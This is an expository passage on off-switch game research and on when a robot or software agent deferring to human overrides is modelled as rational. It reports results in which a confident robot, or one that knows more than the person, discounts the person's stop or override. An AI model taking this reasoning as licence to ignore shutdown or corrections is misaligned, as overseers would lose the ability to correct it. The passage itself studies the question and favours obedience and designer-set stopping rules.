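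Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right decision, letting the person decide has an expected value of 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even though the action is probably good by its own estimate.

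The value of waiting falls if the person makes mistakes:

| How often the person decides correctly | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

In this simplified version, the robot, which is 60% confident that the action is good, should wait only if the person is right more than 60% of the time. If the robot were 95% confident, the person would have to be right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence in some cases. They argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

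Accounting for habit and fatigue creates a problem, because a robot with a more realistic model of human error treats the off switch as weaker evidence of what the person wants and so has less reason to obey it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have, and the robot's choice still depends on both. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds that the system may know things the person doesn't, as when a software agent has read the whole codebase. The person may then override a sound proposal because they lack information, which gives the agent another reason to discount the override.

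*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and chooses the action that best fits them. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the second robot does better on average, provided its model is correct. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are in fact best.

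The result depends on the model being correct. In simulations, a robot that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, but still did better than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to err on the side of obedience.

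They also propose a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to take the same action. If they often would not, the robot probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. Similarly, the robot built by Bobu and colleagues learns little from a push that none of its features explains.

A designer can apply this separation more widely by making the system comply with an override whether or not it can tell what the override means. When a programmer rejects a command, the agent doesn't run it. But on the illustrative figures above, the rejection raises the chance that the command was dangerous only from 1% to about 4%, so the agent has little reason to avoid similar commands in future. It can ask what was wrong and leave its estimate of the programmer's preferences almost unchanged. Similarly, hospital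 software can let a doctor's order through without counting the override as evidence against the alert, and an agent can run an approved command once without treating the approval as permission for the next.

Compliance still needs limits, because stopping is not always safe. If a passenger presses a self-driving car's stop button on a motorway, the car should pull over instead of halting in its lane. A child who presses the button by accident may put everyone in danger. The designer can decide in advance who may stop the system and how it should stop, so the car doesn't have to infer what the passenger wants before it slows down.
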